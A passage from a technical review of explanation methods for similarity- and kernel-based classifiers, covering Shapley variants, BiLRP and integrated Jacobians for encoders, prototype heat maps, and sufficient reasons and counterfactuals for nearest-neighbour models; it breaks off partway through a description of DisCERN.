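RKHS-SHAP can also take correlations between features into account. The calculation above fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, which gives "interventional" Shapley values. "Observational" values instead fill them in according to what is likely given the known features. Suppose two features are always equal and centred on zero, and a model outputs the first. Interventional values give all the credit to the first feature, while observational values split it equally because knowing either feature is enough to predict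 the output. Chau and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the interventional choice true to the model and the observational choice true to the data. Someone who wants to know which features a classifier used would usually want the interventional values.

### Does KernelSHAP approximate the same values?

Mastropietro and colleagues compared SVERAD with KernelSHAP in three settings. On the 20 random vectors, the average correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.72. They then explained the kernel value for each pair among 50 compounds that bind to the adenosine A3 receptor, a drug target, and the average correlation was only 0.36.

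The third comparison used a support vector machine trained to distinguish 287 such compounds from 287 drawn at random from a chemical database. Each compound had 5,487 binary features. The model classified 93% of the test compounds correctly, but the median correlation between the two explanations was 0.12.

They attribute the gap to the limits of KernelSHAP's approximation and conclude that exact values are necessary. But KernelSHAP filled in missing features from 100 training compounds, whereas SVERAD leaves them out, so the two methods would give different scores even without sampling error. For the pair $x$ and $y$, the exact scores with the 32 background vectors have a correlation of 0.78 with SVERAD's.

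Feldmann and Bajorath had already suggested this explanation for SVETA, pointing out that replacing a feature with a background value may affect the similarity differently from omitting it. The SVERAD paper doesn't pursue this idea. SVETA's correlations with KernelSHAP were higher, at 0.82, 0.65 and 0.68 in the same three settings.

Its results do provide a way to test it, because Mastropietro and colleagues also trained a random forest on the compounds. They explained the forest with KernelSHAP and with TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for decision trees and also fills in missing features from background data. These are the median correlations:

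| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Forest: KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP | 0.994 |
| Support vector machine: KernelSHAP and SVERAD | 0.120 |
| KernelSHAP for the support vector machine and TreeSHAP for the forest | 0.758 |
| SVERAD for the support vector machine and TreeSHAP for the forest | −0.040 |

KernelSHAP came very close to the exact values for the forest, even with thousands of features. That doesn't rule out sampling error as the main cause of the gap, because sampling could work worse for a support vector machine. The last two rows are stronger evidence. If KernelSHAP's scores for the support vector machine were SVERAD's scores plus random error, they should correlate with the forest's scores about as weakly as SVERAD's do. But KernelSHAP's correlation with the forest's scores was 0.758. Random sampling error therefore can't explain most of the gap, and the different treatment of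 missing features probably does.

Lamens and Bajorath (2025) found the same pattern of agreement over ten drug targets in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, although they too mention poor convergence and random sampling as likely causes. One could easily test the cause directly for the 15-feature vectors by evaluating all 32,768 feature sets with KernelSHAP's own background data and comparing the result with both methods. Any difference from KernelSHAP would be approximation error, and any difference from SVERAD would come from the value function.

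### Experiments with PKeX-Shapley

Mohammadi and colleagues measured sampling error separately by using the factor-1 rule for both the exact values and the estimates. They trained support vector regression models on synthetic data with 10, 20, 30 or 50 features and explained 100 cases from each dataset. They compared the exact values with estimates from a regression similar to KernelSHAP's.

With 10 features, 200 sampled sets reduced the error to about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was above 9 for 200 sets, still above 1 for 10,000, and about 0.05 for 100,000. The paper's formula adds up the relative errors of all the features, so an error of 9 for 50 features means an average of 18% per feature. Features with scores close to zero can have very large relative errors. Even so, the experiment shows that sampling error can be substantial when there are many features and few samples.

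Another experiment tested whether the scores identify the right features. Only 17 of the 50 features affected the outcome, through a degree-5 polynomial, a degree-10 polynomial or an exponential function, depending on the task. Accuracy was measured by how many of those 17 features were among the 17 ranked highest in each of 100 test cases. PKeX-Shapley did as well as or better than the other methods in all three tasks. RKHS-SHAP and two of the other sampling methods became less accurate as the functions became more complex.

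This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from exactness. The other methods sampled feature sets and also filled in missing values from 100 background cases, so the factor-1 rule may have helped. Running the other methods with the factor-1 rule would separate the two effects. The test also assumes that the trained model relied on the 17 features that generated the data.

The gain in speed is clearer. PKeX-Shapley took slightly more than two seconds per case, while the sampling methods took about 30 seconds even when they used only 500 sets. In a separate timing test, listing every set within 20 seconds was feasible for at most 20 features, whereas PKeX-Shapley could handle 1,000.

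Mohammadi and colleagues also applied the factor-1 rule to the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two samples differ by comparing similarities within and between them. They generated two samples with 20 variables, ten of which had the same distribution in both samples. The ten whose distributions differed got positive scores. The other ten got negative scores because including them lowers the similarities between cases and makes the two samples harder to tell apart.

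## How is similarity between learned representations traced back to the inputs?

Distances between raw pixels or words are a poor measure of similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its values, although it still shows the same thing. Many classifiers therefore compare embeddings that a neural network computes from the inputs. The squared distance $\|e(x)-e(u)\|^2$ is still a sum, but it has one term per embedding dimension instead of one per input feature. If we divide it as before, we might find that dimension 212 contributed 0.3 to the margin, which a reader can't interpret. To get scores for pixels or words, we have to carry the contributions back through the network.

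Most methods for tracing similarity back to the inputs explain a dot product, $e(x)\cdot e(u)$. If all embeddings have length 1, these methods can also explain squared distances, because $\|e(x)-e(u)\|^2=2-2\,e(x)\cdot e(u)$. The margin between a stored example $p$ of the predicted class and an example $n$ of the other class is then twice the difference between their dot products with the query.

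### Why a dot product leads to pairs of features

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start with a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. If $W_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix, the similarity is

$$e(x)\cdot e(u)=\sum_i\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_i\,u_j .$$

Every term contains one feature of each input. As an invented example, let the embedding of $(x_1,x_2)$ be $(x_1+x_2,\;x_2)$. The query $x=(1,2)$ and the stored example $p=(2,1)$ have the embeddings $(3,2)$ and $(3,1)$, so their similarity is 11. It divides into four pair scores:

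| | Feature 1 of $p$ | Feature 2 of $p$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of the query | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Feature 2 of the query | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The 4 in the lower left comes from the query's second feature and $p$'s first. It would be zero if either feature were zero, so it is attributed to both.

### BiLRP

Real encoders aren't linear, so they have no single matrix $W$. Eberle and colleagues' method, BiLRP, uses relevance propagation instead:

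1. For each embedding dimension $m$, propagate the value $e_m(x)$ back to the query's features. This gives scores $R_{im}(x)$ that add up to $e_m(x)$.
2. Do the same for the stored example, which gives $R_{jm}(u)$.
3. Multiply the two sets of scores and add up the products over all dimensions:

$$R_{ij}=\sum_m R_{im}(x)\,R_{jm}(u).$$

The pair scores add up to $\sum_m e_m(x)\,e_m(u)$, which is the similarity. Eberle and colleagues prove this for networks of rectified linear units without biases. A bias is a constant inside the network, so its contribution doesn't belong to any input feature. They first derived the method by passing relevance from each pair of units to pairs in the layer below, then proved that the product gives the same result. For a layer with 1,000 units and an embedding with 100 dimensions, the product needs 200,000 scores instead of a million pair scores.

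The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. The earlier unit, with relevance 10 and contributions of 8 and $-3$, passes back 16 and $-6$ under the simple rule. With $\gamma=0.5$, the 8 counts as 12, and the unit passes back 13.3 and $-3.3$. With $\gamma=0$, BiLRP reduces to multiplying two gradient-times-input maps, which are noisy in deep networks and did worse on a digit-matching task with known answers.

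### Integrated Jacobians

BiLRP requires a propagation rule for every layer. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients instead. A Siamese encoder runs both inputs through the same network. Their method needs a reference $r$ that has zero similarity to every input, and an encoder has no obvious input of this kind. They therefore take a sequence of filler tokens and subtract its embedding from all embeddings, so that $e(r)=0$. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Integrated gradients then divide each embedding dimension exactly:

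$$e_k(x)=\sum_i (x_i-r_i)\,J_{ki}(x),\qquad J_{ki}(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial e_k\big(r+t(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The matrix $J$ is the integrated Jacobian. It holds the average sensitivity of every embedding dimension to every feature on the way from the reference to the input. Writing $e_k(u)$ in the same way and multiplying gives the pair scores

$$A_{ij}=(x_i-r_i)\Big(\sum_k J_{ki}(x)\,J_{kj}(u)\Big)(u_j-r_j),\qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=e(x)\cdot e(u).$$

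A text model represents each token by many numbers, so Möller and colleagues add up the entries for each pair of tokens to get one score. In one pair of sentences with a similarity of 0.82, the scores link "not … good" to "bad" and "coffee" to "coffee".

Getting the exact sum requires changing the model. Subtracting the reference changes the similarities, and cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of zeros, so Möller and colleagues switched to a plain dot product during training and fine-tuned the model. Their best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell only slightly, from 0.876 to 0.859, but the explanation describes the adjusted model, not the original.

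The computation can also be slow. For scores on the tokens' representations in layer 9, 50 steps along the line reduced the error to about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and layers closer to the input had not converged after 2,500. Researchers therefore often stop at a middle layer. At that layer, the vector at the position of "good" may contain information about "not", so its score may partly reflect "not" as well.

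Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, avoid the fine-tuning. They explain CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. Their references are a black image $r$ and a caption of filler tokens $r'$. If $f$ is the similarity, the pair scores for an image $x$ and a caption $u$ add up to

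$$f(x,u)-f(r,u)-f(x,r')+f(r,r').$$

This is close to the similarity only if the last three terms are close to zero. When the method compares two images using the same encoder, the same reference and embeddings of length 1, one of those terms is the reference's similarity to itself, which is 1. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 would then get scores that add up to 1.8 if neither had any similarity to the black reference image.

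### From pairs to one score per feature

To get a list for the query, we add up each row of the pair scores. For integrated Jacobians, the row total is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Big[e\big(r+t(x-r)\big)\cdot e(u)\Big]dt .$$

These are ordinary integrated gradients for the similarity, with the stored example held fixed. For BiLRP, the row total is $\sum_m R_{im}(x)\,e_m(u)$ if the propagation conserves relevance. In both cases, the stored example affects the result only through its embedding.

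If we only want to know which features of the query mattered, we don't need to attribute the similarity to pairs of features, because the similarity to a fixed example is an ordinary function of the query. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can be applied to that function. Moeller and colleagues write that these methods cannot account for interactions between the two inputs, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls integrated gradients inapplicable to models that compare two inputs. These objections hold if we want to know which part of one input matched which part of the other. According to Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, the pair methods need two backward passes through the network for each embedding dimension. With 768 dimensions, this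 took Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, about two minutes per pair of sentences. Relevance propagation can produce the query's row totals in a single pass.

As with distances, explaining a class decision also requires the other class. Because the row totals are linear in the stored example's embedding, we can subtract them:

$$s_i=\sum_m R_{im}(x)\,\big(e_m(p)-e_m(n)\big).$$

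Suppose the example has a stored case $n=(0,2)$ from the other class. Its embedding is $(2,2)$ and its similarity to the query is 10, so the query remains more similar to $p$ than to $n$.

| | Similarity to $p$ | Similarity to $n$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of the query | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 2 of the query | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Feature 2 accounts for most of the similarity to $p$ but does not affect the choice between the classes. If we set it to zero, the difference between the two similarities is still 1.

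Subtracting also helps with the imperfect reference. If $p$ and $n$ share a reference, every term that involves only their reference cancels, including the 1 that inflated the total to 1.8. The scores then add up to the difference between the two similarities, minus the same difference computed at the query's reference. If several stored examples decide the label, weighted averages of their embeddings can replace $e(p)$ and $e(n)$.

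### What the totals hide

Positive and negative pair scores can cancel when they are added into a row total. Moeller and colleagues examined photographs containing two different objects that were both mentioned in the caption. An object's score with its own name was positive in 97.1% of cases, while its score with the other object's name was negative in 65.6%. A part of the image that shows a dog might therefore score $+3$ with the word "dog" and $-2$ with the word "bicycle", for a total of 1 that would look like a weak match.

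The total also doesn't show the reason for a match. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where the strongest link is between the text token "doll" and an image patch that reads "dollar". A list of patch scores would mark that patch as important, but it wouldn't show that CLIP had matched the spelling.

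FIxLIP hides random sets of tokens and patches and fits a model with a score for each one and for each pair. To get a single score for each token and patch, it adds a fraction $p$ of every pair score to each member of the pair, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a token. With $p=0.5$, a pair score of 4 adds 2 to the token and 2 to the patch. A row total would give the patch all 4, because it treats the caption as fixed. Row totals are better for comparing a query with a stored example, because the stored example doesn't change when we classify a new query.

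Baniecki and colleagues measured the loss with images composed of four photographs. They calculated the share of scores that linked words positively to the right photographs or negatively to the wrong ones. As the number of objects rose from one to four, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.37 for single-feature Shapley values, where random scores get 0.25. For Shapley scores of pairs, it stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. Single scores must do badly here, since one number per patch can't be positive for one word and negative for another. The test shows how much the pairs add, but it doesn't show that the single scores are wrong about the total similarity.

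FIxLIP also scores pairs within the same caption or image, which integrated Jacobians don't separate out. Baniecki and colleagues suggest this is why Moeller and colleagues' method ranked tokens poorly in their removal test. But that method did better than FIxLIP whenever the composed images had two or more objects.

A newer method derives pair effects from the scores of single features. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measure how the score of feature $i$ changes as other features are added, and use Shapley values to divide the change among those features. For example, for $f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at $x=(1,2)$, gradient times input gives feature 1 a score of 5, which splits into 1 from feature 1 alone and 4 that depends on feature 2. The split is exact, but any fault in the original scores carries over. Here feature 2 gets a score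 of 8, so the two scores add up to 13 although the output is 5. Baniecki et al. also apply the method to the image-text model MetaCLIP-2 to show how pairs of words such as "black" and "dog" jointly affect the match with an image.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders* uses CLIP's pair scores to predict where people look in a scene as they listen to a sentence. Agreement with human gaze would make the scores useful to psychologists, but it wouldn't show that the scores are faithful to the model.

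### What the explanations revealed about encoders

Eberle and colleagues explained similarities between images in VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. In a video of a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity between nearby frames came from the motionless corner flag, not the player. In two astronomical tables from early printed textbooks, both the borders and the numbers contributed to the similarity. When they compared faces, the last layer before the classifier relied on a few features such as the eyes or nose, while a middle layer used more of the face. This suggested that the middle layer would be better for telling people apart. They confirmed this with a linear support vector machine, which identified 605 people with 62% accuracy from the middle layer and 19% from the last one.

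Text encoders often match words in simple ways. Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to 1,379 pairs of sentences. In a BERT model that averages its token vectors, the largest positive contribution came from matching the markers that separate sentences, which carry no meaning. This model's similarity scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.47. SBERT, which is fine-tuned to judge similarity, relied much less on the markers and reached 0.85. On biomedical texts, both models mostly matched identical or related words, such as "cancer" with "cancer". This works for sentences that mean the same thing, but it can fail when two sentences about cancer contradict each other.

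Opitz and colleagues cite several studies that suggest text encoders don't take enough account of negation. The pair "not … good" and "bad" shows that a model can handle negation correctly, but one well-chosen example isn't enough to tell how often it does. A few strong pairs can give a misleading picture even of a single prediction. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

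For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring image patch for a word lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. It did in 63.3% of cases for one version of the model, and in 83.2% after fine-tuning on similar images. A miss could come from the model or from the explanation method. Because the method stayed the same, the improvement suggests that the model caused at least some of the misses. About half of the worst failures involved objects that usually appear together, such as those in a bathroom or on a baseball field.

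### Similar for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for similar behaviour in encoders trained without class labels.

Researchers combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. A classifier based on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, averaged 88.6% accuracy over the two classes, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy GitHub cases (40%). BiLRP traced the similarity between the representations of two COVID-19 images to the text printed on both.

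Those explanations concern one class at a time. If healthy GitHub images carry similar text, the text would help separate COVID-19 cases from NIH images but not from other GitHub images. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same embeddings, subtracting the similarity to a healthy example would show this, and the result would depend on whether that example came from GitHub or NIH.

The evidence is stronger for CLIP and trucks, because an experiment confirmed what the explanation had suggested. BiLRP traced the similarity of two photographs of garbage trucks to a logo in the corner of both. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every test image, CLIP's accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while a conventionally trained model lost only 0.6 points. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy on the logo images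 back to 85.0%.

The results on fish are harder to interpret. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn by comparing altered copies of images, matched images by the people holding the fish rather than by the fish. On test images that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. The conventional model also lost 2 points, so harder images may explain some of the drop, but they would not easily explain the 7.5 points Barlow Twins lost.

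### Do prototype heat maps mark the right pixels?

Some image classifiers have the comparison built in. ProtoPNet turns an image into a grid of vectors and compares each one with learned prototypes that stand for parts of objects, such as a bird's wing. As Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, describe, the similarity between a prototype $p$ and a grid vector $z$ is

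$$\log\frac{\|z-p\|+1}{\|z-p\|+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a very small number. The highest similarity on the grid becomes the prototype's activation. The last layer adds up the activations, initially with a weight of 1 for the prototype's own class and $-0.5$ for the others.

To show that "this looks like that", ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. With a 7 by 7 grid and a 224 by 224 pixel image, this turns 49 similarities into a smooth map of 50,176 values. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) warns that this leads non-experts to think the method estimated a score for every pixel. It also argues that a position on the grid need not correspond to the same position in the image. Each grid vector can depend on a much larger area than the square it appears to cover.

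Sacha and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. They found the most active prototype, drew its box and changed only the pixels outside it, using gradients to find small changes that would reduce the activation. If the box contained everything the similarity depended on, the activation would stay the same.

| Model | Average fall in activation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
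| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

All four models depended on pixels outside the box. ProtoTree lost the most accuracy even though its activation fell only a little, so a small fall in activation didn't guarantee a stable decision. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet did best because it measures similarity by projecting onto the prototype instead of by distance.

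Because the test searches for the most damaging changes, it shows that pixels outside the box can affect the similarity, but not how much they contributed to it in the original photograph. It also can't show which pixels inside the box mattered.

Sacha and colleagues then retrained the models, hiding random rectangles in the training images and penalising any change in the similarity map when everything outside the highlighted area was removed. With both measures, the fall in ProtoPNet's activation shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 76%. Retraining makes a new model fit its heat maps better, but it doesn't correct the maps of a model already in use. To correct those, one can propagate each prototype's activation back to the pixels. Because the prototype is a fixed vector, this gives a score for each pixel rather than for pairs. Each prototype's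 map explains only one similarity, so explaining the class requires adding up the maps, weighted by the last layer's weights, including the negative ones.

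## Which features are enough for the decision, and which changes would reverse it?

Feature scores show how much each feature contributed, but they don't guarantee what happens when other features change. A doctor might want to know whether a patient's age and blood pressure determine the predicted diagnosis, whatever the other measurements are. She might also want to know the smallest change that would lead to a different diagnosis. Barceló and colleagues study both questions for k-nearest neighbours and give methods that provably answer them correctly for the classifier itself.

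### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in the query guarantee its label. Formally, a set $X$ is a sufficient reason for a query $x$ if every input $z$ with $z_i=x_i$ for all $i\in X$ gets the same label as $x$. The set of all features always qualifies, but it doesn't show which features matter. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature would leave a set that is no longer sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient reason has fewer features.

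Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three yes-or-no features and a classifier with $k=1$ that stores all eight possible inputs. The inputs $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ are positive and the other five are negative. Each input is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier labels an input positive exactly when feature 3 and at least one other feature equal 1.

The query $(0,0,0)$ is negative, and fixing feature 3 at 0 is enough to guarantee that result. Fixing features 1 and 2 at 0 is also enough, because it leaves only $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are both negative. Fixing feature 1 alone fails because $(0,1,1)$ is positive, and fixing feature 2 alone fails because $(1,0,1)$ is positive. So $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ are both minimal, but only $\{3\}$ is minimum, because it has the fewest features.

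To find a minimal sufficient reason, we can start with all the features and try dropping them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would break the guarantee. The result depends on the order in which we try them. We get $\{1,2\}$ if we try feature 3 first, and $\{3\}$ if we try feature 1 first. Someone who saw only $\{1,2\}$ wouldn't learn that feature 3 is enough by itself.

### Counterfactuals

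A counterfactual is an input that the classifier labels differently from the query, and the most informative ones are close to the query. In the example, the closest are $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$, which each differ from the query in two features.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) explains that a counterfactual, a set of features whose change can reverse the label, must share at least one feature with every sufficient reason. Here, the minimal sets of changes are $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, which both contain feature 3 and one member of $\{1,2\}$.

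Barceló and colleagues take a black-and-white image of a handwritten 4 and find the closest image that the classifier separating 4s from 9s labels a 9. The two images differ in 13 of 784 pixels, so changing 12 or fewer would not reverse the label. These 13 pixels mark key differences in the shape of the two digits, and every sufficient reason for the label 4 must include at least one of them. But this comparison doesn't rank the 13 pixels, and changing a different set of 13 might also reverse the label.

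### How hard are they to find?

The difficulty depends on the distance and $k$. In this table, Hamming distance applies to yes-or-no features, and the other two apply to real-valued features.

| Task | Euclidean | City-block | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a counterfactual within a given distance, any fixed $k$ | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason, $k=1$ | P | P | P |
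| Check a sufficient reason, $k\ge3$ | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason, $k=1$ | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason, $k\ge3$ | NP-complete | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

The terms have these meanings:

- P: an algorithm can solve the problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data.
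- NP-complete: it is easy to check a proposed solution, but finding one is as hard as for any problem with this property. Most computer scientists believe that these problems are not in P.
- coNP-complete: it is easy to check a counterexample, but showing that none exists is hard. One input that matches the query on $X$ and gets another label proves that $X$ is not sufficient.
- NP-hard: at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.
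- $\Sigma_2^p$-complete: probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete.

Euclidean distance makes the first two tasks easier because being closer to one example than to another is a linear condition on the input. The inputs with a given label therefore fill a collection of flat-sided regions. To check a sufficient reason, an algorithm fixes the chosen features and uses linear programming to test whether changing the others can move the input into a region with the other label. To find the closest counterfactual, it computes the nearest point in each such region and picks the closest of these.

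But the number of regions rises steeply with $k$. With 500 stored examples per class and $k=5$, the algorithm might have to go through about 2.6 trillion regions. Barceló and colleagues show that a steep rise is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

With city-block distance, finding counterfactuals is hard even if each class has only one stored example. Moving a feature affects the margin only while its value lies between those of the two examples, so a small step may not change the margin at all. We have to choose which features to move all the way. This is like the knapsack problem, where an item's weight is how far the feature must move and its value is how much that changes the margin.

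These results describe the worst case. Barceló and colleagues also computed explanations for $k=1$ on a laptop, using handwritten digits and random data. Even for NP-hard problems, computing an explanation took less than two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. For counterfactuals on random yes-or-no data, the commercial optimiser Gurobi scaled much better than a solver for logical constraints, although it used eight processor threads and the other solver used one. The experiments measured running time, so they don't show how large a typical sufficient reason is.

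### A high score is not a guarantee

In the three-feature example, the scores were $(9,-1,-1)$, but fixing feature 1 at the query's value doesn't guarantee the label. The input $(1,-1,-1)$ has that value, but its squared distance is 20 to $p$ and 19 to $n$, so it gets the other label. Fixing features 1 and 2 isn't enough either, because $(1,0,-2)$ also gets the other label. The only sufficient reason is the set of all three features.

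This happens because a feature's effect on the squared margin is linear and has no limit. If $p$ and $n$ differ on a feature, an extreme enough value of that feature can outweigh everything else.

With more stored examples, the requirement remains strict. If $k=1$ and one feature grows without limit, the nearest example will eventually be the one with the highest value of that feature. We can therefore leave a feature out of a sufficient reason only if the examples with its highest and lowest values both belong to the predicted class (ignoring ties). If the labels of these examples were decided by coin flips, only about a quarter of the features would meet this condition, and leaving out several at once would be harder still.

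Many inputs that break the guarantee could never occur, such as a patient with negative blood pressure. If features 2 and 3 could only lie between 0 and 3, feature 1 would be sufficient, because the margin couldn't fall below 3. Whether a set of features is sufficient therefore depends on which values are permitted, much as a score depends on its reference.

Whether feature 1 is sufficient also depends on the distance. With city-block distance, the scores were $(3,-1,-1)$, and features 2 and 3 can't lower the margin any further, so feature 1 is sufficient even when the other two can take any real value.

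With Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual lies just beyond $(1.95,-0.32,1.68)$, so all three features change and feature 1 moves three times as far as each of the others. Each feature moves in proportion to the difference between $p$ and $n$ on that feature. If the query's value on a feature is halfway between those of $p$ and $n$, the feature has a score of 0, but changing it may still be an efficient way to reverse the label.

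### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest Shapley value?

Marques-Silva and Huang use sufficient reasons to argue that Shapley values are misleading. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that irrelevant features can get nonzero Shapley values and outrank relevant ones, and that relevant features can get a value of 0.

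One of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples has four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. They present it as a decision tree, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=1$ that stored all 16 inputs would give the same outputs.

The query $(0,0,0,0)$ gets the label 0. Its only minimal sufficient reason is $\{2,3,4\}$, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But if the value function averages the output over all possible values of the missing features, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172 and each of the others has $-0.120$.

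Feature 1 gets the largest value because it affects the average output. Three of the 16 inputs have an output of 1, so the average is $3/16$ when no feature is known. Learning that feature 1 is 0 raises the average to $3/8$. But once we know that the other features are all 0, feature 1 makes no difference.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible queries in 61.7% of the functions, and ranked first in 1.9%. The problem is less common for a single query. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in no more than about 10% of queries, and ranks first in no more than about 0.16%. Trained classifiers may also behave differently from a function chosen at random. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank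 relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument from such functions, which might seem artificial, to continuous models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe one with two features that outputs 1 for the query $(1,1)$. Fixing feature 1 at its query value guarantees this output, yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has 0.5. The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is fixed. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average to 1, but fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. These effects cancel, which gives feature 1 its value of 0.

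This failure can't occur if the output we explain is 1 for the predicted label and 0 for any other. A feature that is sufficient on its own then raises the average to 1 whenever we add it, so no other feature can get a higher value. The four-feature example shows that problems remain when it takes several features together to guarantee the decision.

### Replies and corrected scores

Shapley values could simply measure something different from what sufficient reasons identify. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that early advocates claimed more for them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, for example, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

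Under the null player axiom, a feature has no influence only if it never changes the value function. Feature 1 does change it, so the example doesn't violate the axiom. Simpler scores also conflict with relevance. With city-block distance, features 2 and 3 in the three-feature example are irrelevant, since feature 1 is sufficient, but each has a score of $-1$. That score is correct, because leaving the feature out of the distance would raise the margin by 1. The criticism is therefore right that a high score doesn't prove the label depended on the feature, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong about the average or the margin.

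*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attribute the fault to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. The corrected value function is 1 if a set of features is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, feature 1 then gets 0 and the others get $1/3$ each. In Barceló and colleagues' example, feature 3 gets $2/3$ and the others get $1/6$ each. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes other scores that respect relevance.

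The correction also loses information about which features opposed the label. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the corrected scores are never negative. They also depend on a strict requirement, that a sufficient set guarantee the label over all real inputs. In the three-feature example with Euclidean distance, each feature would get $1/3$, although feature 1 supports the label and the other two oppose it.

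Corrected scores can also be slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features must be hard to compute, because deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. The software nuSHAP therefore estimates the corrected scores from random feature orders. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which weakens the guarantee. If the sample is the training data, any continuous feature whose exact value in the query appears in no other row will count as sufficient on its own.

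Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the nuSHAP and SHAP rankings, using the same sampled inputs for both. They scored the overlap among the top five features from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. For k-nearest neighbours, the average over 50 queries was 0.21 on data from the game Connect Four, 0.41 on spam emails and 0.20 on heart scans. The overlap for a decision tree on iris flowers was 0.84, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong as a general statement. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often matters for real nearest-neighbour models, but not which ranking is more useful.

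They also quote researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its role in scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", which is fair, and recommend reassessing the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. But a counterexample doesn't show that any particular one of those conclusions is wrong.

### Using scores to build a counterfactual

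Feature scores can still help to find a counterfactual, even if they don't guarantee a label. Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues (2021), in *DisCERN*, introduced an early method that works as follows:

1. Find the closest stored example with a different label.
2. Rank the features by their LIME or SHAP scores, for either the query or that example.
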